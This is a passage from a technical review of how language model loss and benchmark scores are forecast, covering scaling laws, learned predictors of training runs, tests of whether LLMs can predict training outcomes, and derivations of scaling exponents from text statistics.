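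So forecasting well requires predicting how much probability goes to a few specific wrong answers, and the loss on the correct answer contains no information about that. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting scaling laws to the wrong answers as well. But their correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands. If the wrong answers gain probability on some questions and lose it on others, much of the effect cancels. This is presumably why Bhagia's forecasts came within 2 points on MMLU while ignoring wrong answers.

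### Predicting scores from compute

If the conversion from loss to accuracy causes so much trouble, one could skip it. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Only two constants, A and α, need to be estimated, and they differ from task to task. The formula has no floor like the E in Hoffmann's, so it predicts a perfect score with unlimited compute. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it gives an S-shaped curve.

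The Apple group ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights, all using the same recipe and mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The law also worked for tests that the ladder study had not covered, in which the model writes out an answer or a program.

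When Krajewski and colleagues compared the two methods on their own runs, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, and two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the larger errors to the steep part of the sigmoid, which amplifies errors in the predicted loss. Bhagia and colleagues had found the two-step method more accurate, but under different conditions. Their ladder forecasts reached 80 and 200 times beyond the largest proxy, compared with 6.7 times for Krajewski and colleagues. OLMo 2 7B was also trained on almost 600 tokens per weight, while Krajewski and colleagues used 20 in this comparison and never more than 160. Neither result shows which method would do better under the other's conditions.

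The direct law also has conditions. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so a forecaster can't fit it to a task until some models score above chance by that margin. They also found that each task has a minimum amount of compute below which the fits become unreliable. When they trained a second set of models only on C4, the law still described eight tasks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so a law fitted to one data mixture can be useless for another. The law also describes average scores, which can hide declines on individual problems. Krajewski and colleagues recall that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute, but noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale.

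Another approach avoids proxy runs by using models that other people have already trained. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed what they called observational scaling laws. They collected the benchmark scores of about 100 public models from many families and found that three numbers per model accounted for nearly all the variation, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on similar ones. Within a family f, each of these capability scores S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

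S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

Families differ in the slope θ_f and the starting point ν_f, which measure how efficiently their developers turn compute into ability. The method then predicts accuracy on another task with a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the capability scores. Ruan and colleagues successfully used it to predict some supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. But predicting an untrained model's abilities requires earlier models from the same family to estimate θ_f and ν_f, and a new data mixture starts a new family.

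*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of work to about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, but estimates a different quantity, the scores that the best developers reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after any fine-tuning they choose. For each of six benchmarks, it fits a sigmoid curve that 98 percent of models should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, about six times the compute used to pretrain OLMo 2 7B, the curve is at 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and at 54 percent on a set of hard competition mathematics problems.

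To test whether such boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98 percent. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above it because developers were learning to get more from the same compute. The sigmoid boundaries were only somewhat more accurate than a flat one that ignored compute, with an average error in that share of 2.2 points against 3.6.

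A boundary of this sort helps someone setting a budget, or a regulator who wants to know what a certain amount of compute could produce, but it doesn't predict how a model with a particular specification will perform. Zhang and colleagues found that among models that had only been pretrained, those trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less.

### Do models with the same loss have the same abilities?

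So far the data have caused much of the trouble. That raises the possibility that the loss would determine a model's abilities if the training text stayed the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each recipe they plotted the loss on test answers against the loss on ordinary text and fitted a curve:

L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

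The two E terms are lower limits, and K and κ are constants to fit. New models were then trained with one part of the setup changed at a time, to see whether they landed on the old curve. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, and changing the tokenizer moved it slightly. Changing the model size, context length, learning rate or schedule left it where it was. Replacing the usual transformer network with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, made little difference.

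Their direct comparisons of Llama, a transformer, with Mamba show the contrast. Each model in the table below has about 420 million weights and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. The two models in each row have the same loss on unseen text from the corpus they were trained on.

| Training text | Average test loss, Mamba | Average test loss, Llama | MMLU loss, Mamba | MMLU loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
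| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.88 | 4.04 | 2.14 | 2.24 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | 4.70 | 4.68 | 4.51 | 4.46 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 | 5.04 | 5.33 |

Switching the architecture changes the average by at most 0.16, while switching the training data from FineWeb-Edu to C4 changes it by at least 0.74 and more than doubles the loss on MMLU.

But these losses are measured on correct answers, and a model's loss can follow the curve perfectly even if the model can't do the task. One of the Mamba models never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, although the formula described its loss there as well as anywhere else. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues therefore looked at accuracy. They trained models with various sizes, training lengths and randomly chosen architectures on FineWeb-Edu and tested them on six multiple-choice benchmarks. On each benchmark, models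 with equal loss had similar scores, with some noise. This held when they moved the normalization layers, which keep the network's internal values in a moderate range. They call the relationship the perplexity–capability correspondence. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so equal perplexity means equal loss.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides further support. It compares several strategies for expanding a limited supply of text, and models of all sizes and from all strategies fell on a single curve of accuracy against loss. However, that curve shows average accuracy over five benchmarks. On harder tests such as GSM8K, accuracy was close to chance, so the study used the loss on correct answers instead.

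A change of training data breaks the correspondence between loss and task performance because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and models can reach the same average in different ways. Suppose a validation set is 90 percent prose and 10 percent mathematics. One model has a loss of 2.0 on the prose and 1.5 on the mathematics. Another, trained on less mathematics, has a loss of 1.95 on both. Both average 1.95, but the first is far better at mathematics. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports such differences between public models with the same validation loss and proposes weighting each token by how much it matters for the task.

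Models trained on the same text can also divide up their loss differently. The clearest case is in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025). Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Adding experts lets the model store more without more computation per token, and many of the strongest models use this design. Nakamura and colleagues trained such models on the same 125 billion tokens, increasing the number of experts per layer from 8 to as many as 256 while keeping the number used for each token fixed.

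As Nakamura and colleagues added experts, the training loss fell steadily, and scores on HellaSwag and TriviaQA, a factual quiz, improved. Scores on GSM8K's arithmetic problems improved up to a point and then got worse, even though the loss was still falling. Among models with the same training loss, those that sent each token through more experts did better on GSM8K. Nakamura and colleagues could produce similar gaps by changing the learning rate or how the initial weights were drawn, although Mayilvahanan's group had found that the learning rate made almost no difference to the curve.

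Other work also shows that models with the same perplexity can differ in what they do well. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that mixture-of-experts models recall more facts than ordinary models of the same perplexity but reason no better. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) reports that models deepened during training by copying some of their layers beat conventional models of the same perplexity at simple reasoning steps. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found a similar advantage in networks that run their text through the same layers several times, though the cause is still unknown. Mayilvahanan and colleagues themselves mention the stacking result as a possible exception.

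The two sides mostly used different tests, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Mayilvahanan's group and the 2026 study relied on multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and everyday situations, and Nakamura and colleagues also found that HellaSwag scores track the loss. The exceptions are mostly problems that take several steps to solve. Equal loss is good evidence that ordinary networks trained on the same text will score similarly on tests of knowledge and common sense, but it is not good evidence of similar reasoning ability, or of similar scores across designs that trade storage against computation.

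Models that score the same straight after pretraining can also perform differently after fine-tuning. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) showed that models with the same loss can differ in how well they transfer to other tasks, and that larger models and those trained for longer do better. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights had a loss of 2.61 with the usual amount of weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small. With ten times as much weight decay, its loss was clearly worse, at 2.71, but it did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

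Even where the correspondence holds, it implies only that two models with the same loss can do the same things, not what those things are. As Lourie and colleagues described it in 2026, the data define a curve of capabilities, the loss picks a point on it, and the scaling law determines how much compute is needed to reach that point. The curve is different for every task, and on some tasks it turns downwards. Comparing two architectures doesn't require knowing the curve, since whichever reaches each loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding abilities with less compute. But predicting whether a model will be able to do arithmetic at a loss that no model trained on the same text has yet reached requires extrapolating the curve from its beginning, which is flat if the small models are all still at chance.

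## Can a predictor trained on past runs replace the run?

A scaling law uses only the size, length and final loss of each proxy run. Public logs also record the learning rates, optimizers and full loss curves of thousands of runs, many of them poorly tuned. Several groups have trained predictors on these logs. The predictors are accurate enough to replace some tuning runs in a project that has already trained many similar models. They are less accurate on unfamiliar training recipes, and none has yet been shown to predict how training on a new body of text will affect a model.

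### Correcting a scaling law for the hyperparameters

Hoffmann's formula assumes well-tuned hyperparameters. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, built a predictor called NCPL to correct it for runs with poorer settings. They fitted the formula to the best run at each combination of size and data, then computed how far every run ended from it:

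residual = actual final loss − (E + A/N^α + B/D^β)

NCPL learns to predict this residual from the run's settings, then adds it to the formula's prediction to forecast the loss. A residual of 0.02, for example, means that the settings raised the run's loss by 0.02 compared with a well-tuned run of the same size.

Zhang and colleagues built NCPL by fine-tuning a language model with 1.7 billion weights to output a number. For each run, the input lists the model's dimensions, the number of training tokens, the optimizer, the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the weight decay and a few other settings. The runs came from Marin's public comparison of optimizers and from StepLaw, a public project that varied the learning rate and batch size. They trained NCPL on 3,225 runs of models with up to 430 million weights. The test runs included models with up to 1.2 billion weights that used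 up to ten times more compute than any run in the training set.

The table gives the average error in the predicted loss. XGBoost is a standard method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

| Test runs | Hoffmann's formula | XGBoost | NCPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, familiar sizes | 0.057 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Marin, larger models | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| StepLaw, familiar sizes | 0.070 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
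| StepLaw, larger models | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.022 |

The formula was bound to do badly on poorly tuned runs. On Marin's larger models, where many settings vary at once, fitting a separate formula for each optimizer reduced the error to 0.021, so NCPL's advantage there is modest. But NCPL also learned how settings interact. It correctly predicted that strong weight decay would hurt larger models trained with the optimizer AdamW and help those trained with Lion.

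NCPL's only input about the training text is a label for the project that the run came from. Zhang and colleagues had only two pretraining datasets in their records, and they say NCPL probably can't extrapolate to a new dataset or architecture without further training.

### Forecasting test scores from the start of a run

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) predicts downstream task scores instead of loss. Its network, NeuNeu, needs the first 20 percent of the target run. It takes the model's accuracy at each checkpoint so far, the amount of compute between checkpoints, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint assigns to 256,000 pieces of validation text. The separate probabilities preserve information that an average loss would discard. NeuNeu outputs percentiles for the accuracy at any later point the user chooses.

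Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 public runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. They tested it on runs with new seeds, on a dataset they had left out, and on other model families of up to 12 billion weights. NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual sigmoid that predicts accuracy from loss, even though the sigmoid was given the true later losses.

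But the sigmoid did not receive the run's early scores, which account for most of NeuNeu's advantage. A version of NeuNeu that used only early scores achieved about 90 percent of the improvement, and the token probabilities supplied the rest. Adding the average validation loss to the early scores didn't help.

NeuNeu also worked on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had withheld from its training, whereas a sigmoid must be fitted separately to each task. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the sigmoid. Its average error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag but 5.3 on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions on which Magnusson's models had shown no trend.

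NeuNeu can therefore handle a new dataset without a description of it, because the dataset has already affected the early scores. But the developer has to complete a fifth of the run to get those scores.

### How much do design and data features add?

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, worked from finished models. They collected 92 open models with between 11 million and 110 billion weights, and used XGBoost to predict their benchmark scores. One predictor received only the numbers of weights and training tokens. The other could also use details of the architecture and the composition of the training text, such as the shares of web pages, books and code. The additional features reduced the error on every benchmark, by between 3 and 28 percent of its size. Some of the average errors, in percentage points, were:

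| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Scale only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MMLU, five examples in the prompt | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Scale is the main predictor of scores on HellaSwag and MMLU, while data composition matters more for LAMBADA. The share of code in the training data had one of the clearest effects. Models trained on more code did better on programming, but above about 20 to 25 percent code they did worse on language tasks. Liu and colleagues then trained 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures for 10 billion tokens each, and the results largely agreed with the regression. These experiments are useful support because the 92 models differ in many ways at once, so a correlation among them need not be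 causal.

Some of the added features aren't available before training. Many developers don't publish the composition of their training text, so Liu and colleagues generated 5,000 to 10,000 passages from each finished model without a prompt and classified them. A predictor that uses these passages can help explain a score, but it can't forecast the score of an untrained model. Decision trees also extrapolate badly. Each tree sorts models into groups and predicts the same value for every model in a group, so the prediction stops changing with size beyond the largest model in the records.

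### Can language models predict a run from its specification?

Language models have absorbed much of the published research on training, so one could ask them how a run will turn out. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ArchitectureIQ* with 500 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives the rule that generates a synthetic dataset and the code for three training recipes, and asks which recipe will achieve the best test result. Ren and colleagues invented the datasets, so nobody could have read the answers in an earlier paper.

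The networks are tiny. Most fit mathematical functions or sort points into two classes, and some predict the next token in sequences drawn from a vocabulary of 24 to 48 tokens. Ren and colleagues trained each recipe with ten seeds and kept a question only if the best recipe's worst run beat every other recipe's best run. The correct answer therefore doesn't depend on a lucky seed, but the test excludes questions where the top recipes perform similarly.

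The best language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered about 76 percent correctly, where guessing would earn 33 percent. Ten human researchers each answered 50 of the questions. The best of them scored 66 percent and the average was 51 percent. Ren and colleagues also varied the number of recipes, k, and found that accuracy roughly followed

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k

Someone who knows a fraction *a* of the answers and guesses the rest would get this score. With three recipes, an accuracy of 76 percent corresponds to knowing about 65 percent of the answers.

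Much of this knowledge concerns optimizers. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 87 percent of the time when the recipes differed only in the optimizer and its settings, but 58 percent of the time when they differed only in architecture. A simple rule explains part of the difference. In training runs this short, the recipe that moves the weights furthest without becoming unstable often wins. With the Adam optimizer, a weight can move by about the learning rate η at every step, or ηT over T steps. With Adagrad, the steps shrink as η/√t and add up to about 2η√T. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight can therefore move about 1 in 1,000 steps with Adam, but only about 0.06 with Adagrad.

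Ren and colleagues turned this idea into a set of decision rules that scored 78 percent, slightly more than any language model, although they developed the rules on the same questions. Letting the language models reason for longer didn't reliably help, which suggests that they were applying rules of thumb rather than working through the training process step by step.

The distance that the weights can travel doesn't depend on what the data contain, so Ren and colleagues tested whether the models' predictions did. They built 52 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair compared the same three recipes on different datasets, chosen so that a different recipe won on each dataset. In one such pair, from a related set, the datasets are token sequences that differ only in how predictable the next token is, and this difference changes which architecture wins.

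When the winning recipe differs between the two questions in a pair, a predictor that gives the same answer to both can be right at most half the time. The four language models tested scored 46 to 50 percent and changed their answer on only 6 to 23 percent of the pairs. When the same recipe won both times, their accuracy was 81 to 95 percent.

A harder set of 25 pairs gave a similar result. GPT-6 Astra, with maximum reasoning, answered 52 percent of the questions correctly and got both answers right on three pairs, about as many as random guessing would get. Claude Opus 5 chose the same recipe for both datasets in all 25 pairs. Pairs with a reversed winner were hard to find, so ignoring the data lowers accuracy only a little on the main test. But the networks in these tests are far smaller than language models, and ignoring the data could lower accuracy much more in pretraining, where changing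 the text can change a test score a lot.

### Forecasting after seeing a fifth of the run

Tea Leaves, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from 682 real runs, sets an easier problem. Its forecasters start from the first 20 percent of each run's curve, which already reflects the effects of the data, architecture and seed so far.

Zhao and colleagues calculate skill relative to the last-value baseline as follows:

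r = average error of the forecast / average error of repeating the last value

skill = 1 − geometric mean of r over the runs

Suppose a forecaster's error is 0.25 times the baseline's on one run and 1.5 times the baseline's on another. The geometric mean of these ratios is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, so the skill is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. Zhao and colleagues average first within groups of runs from the same source and then across groups, so that a large project doesn't dominate the score.

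The main comparison is with LC-PFN, a network that extends a run's curve using only the values recorded so far. The last column covers runs that individuals and institutions had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reward curves | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

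The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and LC-PFN on loss curves is small enough to be due to chance. The language models are clearly ahead on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, but they still remove less than half of the baseline's error. Community runs are harder to predict, mainly because their owners logged fewer measurements.

No forecaster reliably warned of failing runs. Zhao and colleagues took 100 runs that eventually failed, for example because the reward collapsed, and matched each with two healthy ones. When one false alarm was allowed for every five healthy runs, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36 percent of the failures, and decision trees using statistics of the curve caught 41 percent. A threshold on one logged quantity caught about half, but that same quantity had been used to define many of the failures.

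When language models predicted loss curves, having each run's settings, description and code made little difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.71 with the curve alone and 0.65 with the other information added. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a run's information with that of another run from the same source, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol and a related model barely changed. The information did help where the early curve was misleading. It cut Claude Opus 5's error by about a third when the learning rate was still rising for much of the observed period.

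Zhao and colleagues also withheld the whole curve for 100 runs, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to predict from the specification alone. Its error was then 32 percent larger than that of a baseline that repeats the last value from the first fifth of the run. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given that first fifth, its error was 61 percent smaller than the baseline's. It was better at ranking runs. On another 100 runs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual final values was between 0.61 and 0.82 within each source, where 1 is a perfect order. Some of this ranking is easy, because larger models and longer runs usually end with a lower loss.

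### Interpolation, and what would be evidence of more

The clearest sign that these predictors interpolate is that NCPL's skill fell when similar runs were removed from its training records. Zhao and colleagues retrained NCPL on their own collection, with the early curve as an additional input. Its skill was 0.79 when the records included other runs from the same sweep as the run being predicted, which differ only in settings such as learning rate, seed or width, and 0.28 when they removed the whole sweep. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because retraining on the same data gave noticeably different scores, and averaging these would raise the lower figure to 0.37.

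A much simpler method did better in both cases. It finds the five past runs whose early curves look most similar and averages how they continued. Its skill was 0.85 with the sweep included and 0.57 without it. The original tests of NCPL held out particular combinations of size, data and optimizer instead of whole sweeps, so other runs from the same sweeps remained in the training records.

Language models also predict better when they are shown similar past runs. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar runs from other sweeps cut its error by 39 percent, while three random runs made almost no difference. A laboratory that has trained hundreds of similar models can therefore make forecasts using logs it already has, but this doesn't help with a recipe that has no similar past runs.

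There is some evidence that a predictor can transfer between projects. On 14 runs from a project outside its training records, the original NCPL had about half the error of a baseline that repeats the last observed value. That is impressive for a forecast that uses only a run's settings and no data from the run itself, but the sample is small and the runs were conventional.

Language models can also predict the effect of a change that doesn't yet show in the early curve. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models and, in half of them, froze the embeddings (the weights that represent individual tokens) from step 150, after the observed part of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would add 0.098 to the loss, and it added 0.116. But all 36 pairs test the same change, under three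 learning rates, two schedules and six seeds. It isn't hard to guess that freezing part of a network will raise the loss, so the estimate of the increase is more informative than the perfect score.

Stronger evidence would come from testing the forecaster on many different changes, including some that help and some whose effects would surprise an experienced researcher. It would have to predict the resulting loss or score from the specification alone, before anyone trained the models, and do better than copying the result of the most similar past run. Its forecasts should get clearly worse when it is given another run's settings. To show that it uses the data, the test would also need pairs of real training texts for which one recipe does better on the first text and the other does better on the second. The forecaster would have to rank the recipes correctly on both texts far more often than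 chance.

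## Can scaling exponents be calculated from the text itself?

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measure two statistical properties of the training text and use them to calculate the data exponent, which describes how fast the loss falls as the amount of text grows. By contrast, predictors trained on past runs make little use of the text, and Hoffmann's formula accounts only for its number of tokens. The calculated exponents matched the results from small models trained on two collections of text. Nobody has tested the calculation at the scale of a modern language model, and rival theories derive exponents with hardly any information about the text.

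### How far back a model can learn to look

Words some distance apart in a text are often connected. If a story mentions a dog, "bark" becomes more likely a sentence later, and the connection weakens with distance. To measure this, Cagnetta and colleagues count how often each token μ comes n places before each token ν, and subtract the frequency expected if the two were unrelated:

C(n) = P(μ, then ν n places later) − P(μ) × P(ν)

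With their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, this gives a table of 67 million numbers for each distance. They summarize a table by its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern of association in it. This value falls roughly as n^−β. (This β has nothing to do with the one in Hoffmann's formula.)

A model sees only a finite sample of the language. Frequencies estimated from P tokens have random errors of about 1/√P, just as a poll becomes more accurate with the square root of the number of people asked. Correlations weaker than this noise are invisible, so there is a greatest distance n* at which a model can learn to use earlier tokens. Leaving out constants, this horizon is where the correlation equals the noise:

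(n*)^−β = P^(−1/2), so n* = P^(1/(2β))

The benefit of a longer horizon depends on the second property. Let Hₙ be the uncertainty about the next token that would remain for a perfect predictor who had read the previous n tokens. It falls towards a limit H∞, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the difference shrinks as n^−γ. Putting the horizon in place of n gives the loss above the limit:

L − H∞ ∝ (n*)^−γ = P^(−γ/(2β))

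The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β), with no constants to fit to the losses of proxy runs.

This assumes that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything inside its horizon. If its errors there shrink only as P^−δ, the exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks, tables of word sequences and kernel methods, which work with fixed features, to be too slow. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens can form 67 million contexts of two tokens and 550 billion of three. A learner that treats most of these as unrelated will never see enough examples, but a deep network can learn that many of them are alike.

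They checked the assumption directly on a GPT-2-style model, using predictions from contexts of up to 12 tokens and only datasets large enough for the horizon to have passed that length. At every length, the remaining error fell faster than P^(−γ/(2β)).

### Testing the prediction

TinyStories is a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models from scratch on portions of each, retuning the hyperparameters for each amount of text. Most of the models had about 98 million weights. They also trained larger ones, with up to 600 million weights on WikiText, to make sure that the amount of text, not the size of the network, was limiting the loss.

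| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (uncertainty) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, all datasets in the comparison | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text should lengthen the horizon by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or about 3.7, and cut the excess loss by about 35 percent. On WikiText, the same increase should lengthen the horizon by a factor of 3.4 and cut the excess loss by 28 percent.

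The measured exponents agree with the predictions, but on TinyStories the agreement weakens as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the horizon approaches the longest context the model can read.

They also plotted, for each n, how the loss on tokens predicted from exactly n earlier tokens changes with the amount of training text. When n is larger, the curve bends only after more training text and ends at a lower loss. If the theory is right, dividing the amount of text by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make all these curves coincide, and they did on both collections. This is less likely to happen by chance than one correct slope, because the same two exponents have to align dozens of points.

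LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories were an exception. Their curves coincided best when β was set to about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. The formula would give an exponent of 0.25 for a β of 0.65, yet the overall loss of these models was still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

### What the calculation still needs

Anyone with the text can find β by counting. That doesn't work for γ, because almost every context of more than a few tokens occurs only once. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore used the losses of their own trained models as estimates of Hₙ. Several architectures gave consistent values of γ, so one good model may be enough, but this method still requires training it. On WikiText the estimate uses only contexts of one to three tokens, because losses for longer contexts were still falling as the dataset grew.

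The largest datasets in these experiments gave a horizon of a few tens of tokens, which is a few sentences at most. With WikiText's β, extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 4,096, the length of one of OLMo 2 7B's training sequences, would take about 10,000 times as much text. This estimate assumes that correlations keep fading at the same rate, but on WikiText the rate changes after about 32 tokens.

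There is better evidence that γ continues to apply over long distances. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) used four open models to measure how much each doubling of the context improves predictions, in documents of up to 131,000 tokens. Every doubling improved predictions, by an amount that shrank as a power of the context length. The exponents were 0.27 to 0.36 for books and 0.31 to 0.38 for scientific documents, close to the two values of γ in the table. Because this method compares losses at two context lengths, the unknown limit H∞ cancels out.

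For computer code and formal mathematical proofs, however, the improvement per doubling stayed flat or rose at first, so no single γ describes them. A calculation for a mixture of prose and code would need more than one exponent.

Even for prose, a power law that holds over the measured range may not continue forever. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) points out that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the apparent law could be an effect of limited samples. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives a curve that eventually levels off. The curve fits most published measurements well, but those made with Qwen and Llama models were still falling where it flattens.

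The calculation also supplies only one of the five constants in Hoffmann's formula, so a developer would still need proxy runs to find the other four. It doesn't predict scores on any task. The uncertainty in WikiText's exponent comes mostly from β, and an error of 0.025 changes the predicted excess loss by 19 percent over a thousandfold increase in text.

### Power laws from data that have none

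The calculation derives a power law in the loss from power laws in the text. But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't. They randomly linked about 8,000 points, each representing a token, with some 50,000 connections. They then generated sequences by repeatedly moving to a neighbouring point, with each neighbour equally likely. In such a random walk, correlations fade exponentially with distance, and no token is vastly more common than the rest.

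Small transformers trained on these walks still followed power laws, with an average exponent of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size. For data, the best exponential curve had about 24 times the squared error of a power law.

Estimating each step's probability by counting would give a similar result. After D tokens, the estimates are off by about 1/√D. The excess loss grows with the square of those errors, so it falls as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. The transformers learned somewhat more slowly.

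On these walks only the current token helps to predict the next one, so a model gains nothing from a horizon longer than one token. More data can only reduce the errors within that horizon, which is the case where δ sets the exponent. The random walks therefore don't refute the calculation for real text, but they do mean that a power law in the loss is not, by itself, evidence that a growing horizon causes it.

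Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data more realistic in steps. They started with text generated from a table of which token follows which in FineWeb-Edu, then used text generated by tiny transformers, and finally used FineWeb-Edu itself. The networks trained on each dataset had two layers and a context length of 50 tokens.

| Training text | Approximate floor of the loss | Size exponent | Data exponent |
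|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from pairs of tokens | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The size exponent halves along the way, while the data exponent changes much less. The data exponent is 0.55 for text with dependencies only between neighbouring tokens and 0.41 for real text. With a longer context, a larger batch and the conventional setup instead of μP, the data exponent for FineWeb-Edu was 0.51. Changing the training setup therefore moved it almost as much as replacing real text with the simpler text did.

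These data exponents are more than twice those of Cagnetta and colleagues, and part of the reason may be the way each group fitted its curves. Barkeshli's group included a floor in the fit and found that leaving it out can make an exponent less than half as large. The reason is simple. For a loss L = E + B/P^α, where E is the floor, the slope on a logarithmic plot is

α × (L − E)/L

If the floor makes up half of the loss, a straight line fitted to the loss on log-log axes gives an exponent of only half α. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines without subtracting a floor, both to estimate γ and to measure the exponents of their trained models. Their comparison is fair because they treated the predicted and measured exponents the same way, but these exponents may apply only to the range they tested and shouldn't be compared directly with Hoffmann's 0.28.

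### Exponents that don't depend on the text

Liu, Liu and colleagues at MIT (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that the text has little to do with the exponents. They derive a data exponent of 1/3 from the last step of a language model's calculation, the softmax function, which turns the network's scores for each token into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The next token is often fairly predictable, so the correct distribution is peaked, and the network needs large scores to match it.

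Suppose that the scores have a typical size s, already large but still well below its target. The excess loss is then proportional to 1/s, and the gradient, its rate of change, to 1/s². Since the gradient drives the growth of s, training for a time t gives:

ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s³ ∝ t and excess loss ∝ 1/s ∝ t^(−1/3)

Time here means the sum of the learning rates so far. When each training step uses new text, this sum grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The derivation's only assumption about the text is that its next-token distributions are peaked.

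The Pythia models, a public family with many saved checkpoints, support the result. Fits with a free exponent gave values from 0.31 to 0.37 for four of them. But the scores in these models stopped growing partway through training, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The MIT group attributes the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights. The group saw the same thing in a toy model but couldn't derive the exponent there.

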